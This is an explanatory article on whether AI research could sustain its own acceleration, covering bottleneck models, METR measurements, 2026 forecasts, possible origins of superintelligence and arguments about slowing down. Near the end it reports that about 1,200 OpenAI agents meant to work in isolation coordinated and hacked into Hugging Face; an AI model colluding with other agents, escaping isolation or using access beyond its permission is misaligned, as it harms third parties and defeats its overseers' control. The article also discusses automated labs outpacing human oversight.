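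Data could be a bottleneck for similar reasons. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. A company can filter bad text out of its training set only once. Better practice problems are more promising, because a company can keep making them and AI can help. However, OpenAI's agents were still rather poor at building training environments in late 2026. Data for AI research may be the easiest to get, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result.

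### Tasks that only people can do

Human judgment is a bottleneck if agents find the easy improvements and then get stuck. Tom Cunningham and others at METR tested this in July 2026 by having an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that open-source contributors compete to train as fast as possible. People's improvements cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agent's first improvements cost less per percent, but its gains nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars.

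Cunningham compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly takes every apple within reach, and sending more agents of the same height does not get the rest. A taller agent would help, so the important question is how fast the models' reach increases.

Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, three doublings would reduce people's share of the work from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

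Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this progress to software, the part that would continue with fixed compute. Even so, he finds that AI takes over new tasks about 3.5 times as fast as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The efficiency of the AI researchers barely meets its own threshold, with an r of 1.07. Both measures have to be high enough, because AI researchers are little use if there are too few of them or if they can't do the remaining tasks.

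Tadepalli drew the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. For one thing, the model has no limit on experiments, and adding one could only lower the figure. Knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

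His optimism about automation assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is reasonable for programming. But a research director may need only a few minutes to see that an experiment isn't worth running, and OpenAI's staff still thought they were better at this than agents that could work alone for hours. If a few short decisions like this are hard to automate, measuring longer time horizons won't reveal it.

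### Spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably improve some parts of training much faster than others, and this could produce a short burst of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the efficiency of the whole is

A = 1 / (1/A₁ + 1/A₂).

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 1 and AI can improve only A₂. Doubling A₂ makes the whole 33 percent more efficient, the next doubling adds 20 percent, and the one after that adds 11 percent. However much A₂ improves, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start.

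A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. A company could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration one year and fail it the next, after its agents had used up the improvements they were good at finding. Progress could pick up again if the agents learned to work on the remaining part, or if somebody found a new approach with more room to improve.

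Acceleration might also be limited to a few kinds of ability. The feedback depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, which is work that computers can often check quickly, but not on AI getting better at medicine, management or law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities, along with mathematics and programming, are more likely to accelerate in the near future.

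A system produced by such an acceleration could be far better than any person at designing training methods and still fall well short of superintelligence. It might lead there indirectly if it discovered a way to learn from very few examples. Today's models need far more examples than people do, so successors that used such a method could become good at subjects where data are scarce. Nobody knows whether the kind of optimisation that AI is now good at leads to such discoveries.

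### The slower loop through revenue and chips

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips, but a company with better AI can sell more of it and buy more chips. Davidson and three colleagues modelled this wider loop in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues use Davidson's method to add the economic feedback to the feedback through research. For the feedback to sustain itself, the total has to exceed 1, and it can do so even when neither kind does on its own.

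The earlier calculation gave 0.56 for research, which leaves 0.44 for the economy to supply. If the only economic effect is that more money buys more training compute, and capability responds as strongly to compute as to algorithms, each ECI point has to increase a company's budget by about 7 percent (0.44 / 6.5).

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8 percent per point (ln 3 / 14). Cunningham and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it probably overstates the effect of better models, because revenue also grew as more people heard about the products and companies gradually adopted them. It still suggests that the economic loop could matter about as much as the research loop.

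So far investors have paid for much of the expansion, expecting revenue that may not arrive. The expansion has had little effect on the wider economy. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

This loop is also much slower. A company can start using an improved algorithm within days, but a chip factory or a power station takes years to build. Opponents can also block construction more easily than a change to software. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

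## Late 2026: Forecasts, and the kinds of origin they describe

Nobody yet knows whether AI research will begin to sustain its own acceleration, but in 2026 several people predicted when it would. Their dates are hard to compare because they predicted different events.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 was 60 percent or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30 percent. Axios reported Clark's forecast as a prediction that an AI would train its successor, but his definition only requires an AI that could plausibly build its successor unaided. The forecast could therefore come true even if the company with such an AI kept all its researchers and never let the AI attempt to build a successor.

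OpenAI's target is to build a "true automated AI researcher" (quoted in Toner et al.) by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company claims to be making strong progress. OpenAI met its previous target, the research intern, by its own measurements and under a definition that left people in charge. Whether it meets the 2028 target will depend a lot on how it defines a researcher.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

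- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could do all white-collar work.

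*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines superintelligence, a further step, as a system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave a date for the Automated Coder. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered the two more capable systems.

| Source | Event | Date |
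|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | An AI that could build its own successor unaided | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Chan and colleagues, September | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
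| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

Clark also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The paper adds that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

### The November revision

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

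Then METR published its study of Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's finding, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues published these results quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

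The new dates rely heavily on METR's estimate, which is imprecise. Its range of 1.3 to 3 times, with AI responsible for 80 percent of the increase, implies that AI alone made progress 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast.

The forecast also depends on how people extend the trend. One version of the group's model assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If the factor keeps growing by 0.5 every six months, it will reach 2.7 in November 2027. If instead the part above 1 keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, as it did when it grew from 0.2 to 0.7, the factor will reach 9.6. Two data points aren't enough to tell which is right.

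Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She also reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz more cautiously puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also reports that Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual start, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

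### Evidence for later dates

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these rest on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than they imply. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

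The choice of starting point alone shifts the forecast by about a year. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so three hours can serve as the task length at which they succeed half the time. A three-month project takes about 520 working hours, which is 7.4 doublings from three hours. If the length doubles every 131 days, the rate METR has measured since 2023, agents would be able to complete half of three-month projects by the middle of 2029.

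Naam's comparison is a useful correction, but researchers at OpenAI have been giving agents harder tasks over time, which would hide some of the improvement in OpenAI's figures.

Past forecasts give some reason to distrust very late dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

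If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's target, which was 17 months away in October, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031. But Todd's record covers a period in which existing trends mostly continued. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will start to accelerate its own research, because forecasts about that can't be tested yet.

### Why the evidence doesn't settle it

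The experts at the Georgetown workshop met in July 2025, before nearly all of these measurements. Toner and colleagues report that they kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The report describes four:

- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the work. The gain in productivity starts at perhaps 20 percent and rises to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times, as faster progress removes each bottleneck.
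- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the work, but the discoveries are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- Amdahl's law, named after a rule in computing: AI speeds up some tasks enormously, but the tasks it can't do limit the pace of the whole.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress requires some new kind of work that only people can do.

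A laboratory that works 1.7 times as fast as before fits all four. Both sides can also explain away evidence against their view. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can reply that they need better software for it. A growing share of automated tasks looks like the start of an explosion, but someone who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check.

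METR's report had the same problem. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is only weak evidence for an explosion, because a bottleneck may not be visible until a company runs into it.

Some observations would still help. If people keep a fifth of the work and do it no faster, progress can never be more than five times as fast as before. A larger speedup at any laboratory would rule out this version of Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work, and the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. OpenAI's questions about who had the ideas behind its models were a rough attempt to measure that share.

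Experts agree much more widely that an explosion is possible. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said automating AI research could cause one, although "could" covers a wide range of probabilities. Twenty called such automation a severe and urgent risk.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden estimated r, the number that determines whether progress speeds up after full automation, at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table, whose figures are not theirs, shows how many times software efficiency would double in the first year after AI took over all the research. As before, it assumes that a doubling now takes 4.5 months and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. At today's pace, software efficiency doubles 2.7 times a year.

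| r | If research starts at today's pace | If automation at once makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 doublings | 3.8 doublings |
| 1.2 | 3.0 doublings | Infinite after 4 months |
| 3.6 | Infinite after 11 months | Infinite after 5 weeks |

Where the table shows infinite growth, real software would run into the limits of its chips, and nobody knows how far away those are.

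The size of the initial jump matters as much as r. With r at the central estimate and progress starting at today's pace, people would hardly notice a change in the first year. With a tenfold jump, the surge would be over in months. A jump that large requires enough chips to test the ideas of all the new AI researchers, so answering Whitfill and Wu's open question about experiments is probably more important than finding a better estimate of r. Davidson has also built a simple model, which Lifland and colleagues use as one of their methods. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can drive an explosion.

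### Five levels of self-improvement

Researchers in China have proposed a scale for how close AI systems are to building themselves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes their preprint of 10 September, which had not been peer reviewed. The scale runs from level 1, where people lead most of the development, to level 5. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same scale, by Duan and colleagues. In that summary, systems at the lowest level carry out improvements, and those at the highest improve the process of improvement itself.

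Most of the work agents did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 belongs on the lower levels, because people still chose which improvements to pursue. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own program on the first three levels. That program improves stored skills for robots and similar agents but leaves the underlying model unchanged.

Some much less powerful systems fit the top level better. Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and EURISKO had heuristics for making heuristics more than forty years ago, though it eventually stopped producing useful new ones. The levels measure how much of the process a system can change, but not how much better it gets each time. A system would need to do well on both to bootstrap its way to superintelligence.

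### Four possible origins

A superintelligence could come about in at least four ways, and the forecasts do not all describe the same one.

| Origin | Who makes the decisive choices | How well people would understand the result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People design it with AI as a tool | Human researchers | They would know the recipe, but not how the model reaches its answers | Probably years |
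| An automated laboratory designs it | AI, within a goal and budget that people set | They might not understand even the recipe | Perhaps months |
| It emerges across many companies | Nobody in particular | Each company would know its own part | As fast as ideas and products spread |
| Research ability surges while other abilities lag | AI in research, people elsewhere | Poorly, but they could still judge its work in fields where it was weak | Fast in research, slower elsewhere |

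Design by people with AI tools is closest to what companies do now. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that for years developers have used each generation of models to write code for the next. He adds that attempts to have models improve AI systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. This origin would look more likely if laboratories kept hiring researchers and those researchers kept getting credit for the central ideas. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra fits this origin well, and its account of GPT-6.2 Astra fits slightly less well because some ideas came up in conversation with an agent.

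An automated laboratory would choose its own experiments and interpret the results. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, also quoted by Fortune, thinks Anthropic's figures show research moving steadily in this direction, and calls it probably the worst idea in human history. Chan and colleagues warn that people who stop doing the research could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without fully understanding it because Lean checked every step, but nobody has a similar tool for checking the goals of a new AI.

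The clearest evidence for this origin would be a company whose models kept improving at the same rate while its researchers were away for a few months. A less drastic sign would be a company that gave most of its experimental compute to experiments that AI designed. According to The Indian Express, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic.

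Drexler's picture of separate AI services would lead to superintelligence emerging across many companies. One company's model might write the training problems, another's might design the chips, and a third might combine ideas that had leaked from both. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that in a sense it is already happening. An origin spread across companies would look more likely if improvements that started at one company regularly appeared at its rivals within months, and less likely if one company pulled steadily ahead. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models, but the drop has too many possible causes to favour either view.

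In the last case, AI becomes superhuman at AI research but not at most other things. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop thought it obvious that an excellent AI researcher would be good at many other jobs. Others thought each new field would require costly data. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to how many examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how much it can achieve by thinking in fields where even the best experts have to run one experiment before they can design the next. For example, a cleverer drug designer can't shorten a year-long trial on patients unless simulations can replace some of the testing.

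A narrow surge could become the first stage of superintelligence, though it would not count as superintelligence itself. Researchers could watch for one by giving each new model jobs it had no training data for and counting how many examples it needed to learn them. If that number stayed high while the models' research improved quickly, the lag before superintelligence would probably be long. Lifland and colleagues seem to expect a short one. They think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, and give roughly even odds that an AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist by the end of that year.

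### Choosing the pace

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but people could choose to. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If such a delay is feasible, political decisions could move the date by more than most of the technical disagreements do.

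Companies had more immediate reasons to consider slowing down in 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restricted its work with Astra the following month. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

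*AI #197*, a later edition of Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes some practical steps. Amodei said what he thought legislation should include, and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the company in some form. OpenAI also published a record of how well its models predict text before any further training, and suggested that outsiders could use this measure to track the pace of progress. Limiting one model may not slow research much by itself, since OpenAI's researchers used most of the chips freed from Astra in August on other models.

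There are serious arguments against slowing down. Chan and colleagues expect faster AI progress to bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades, so people could die because of a delay. They also warn that a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except one it favoured. Finally, a company that stops may let a less careful rival build superintelligence first.

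*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to study whether to start recursive self-improvement when someone else faces the same choice. An example with invented numbers shows why people disagree about this. Suppose that each of two companies values the outcome at 10 if both wait, 3 if both start, and 0 if it waits while the other starts. If starting alone is worth 12, each company does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end up with 3. If the danger of losing control reduces the value of starting alone to 8, each prefers to wait as long as it is confident that the other will too. Evaluators inside both companies could provide that confidence. When starting alone is worth 12, the companies would also need somebody to enforce an agreement to wait.
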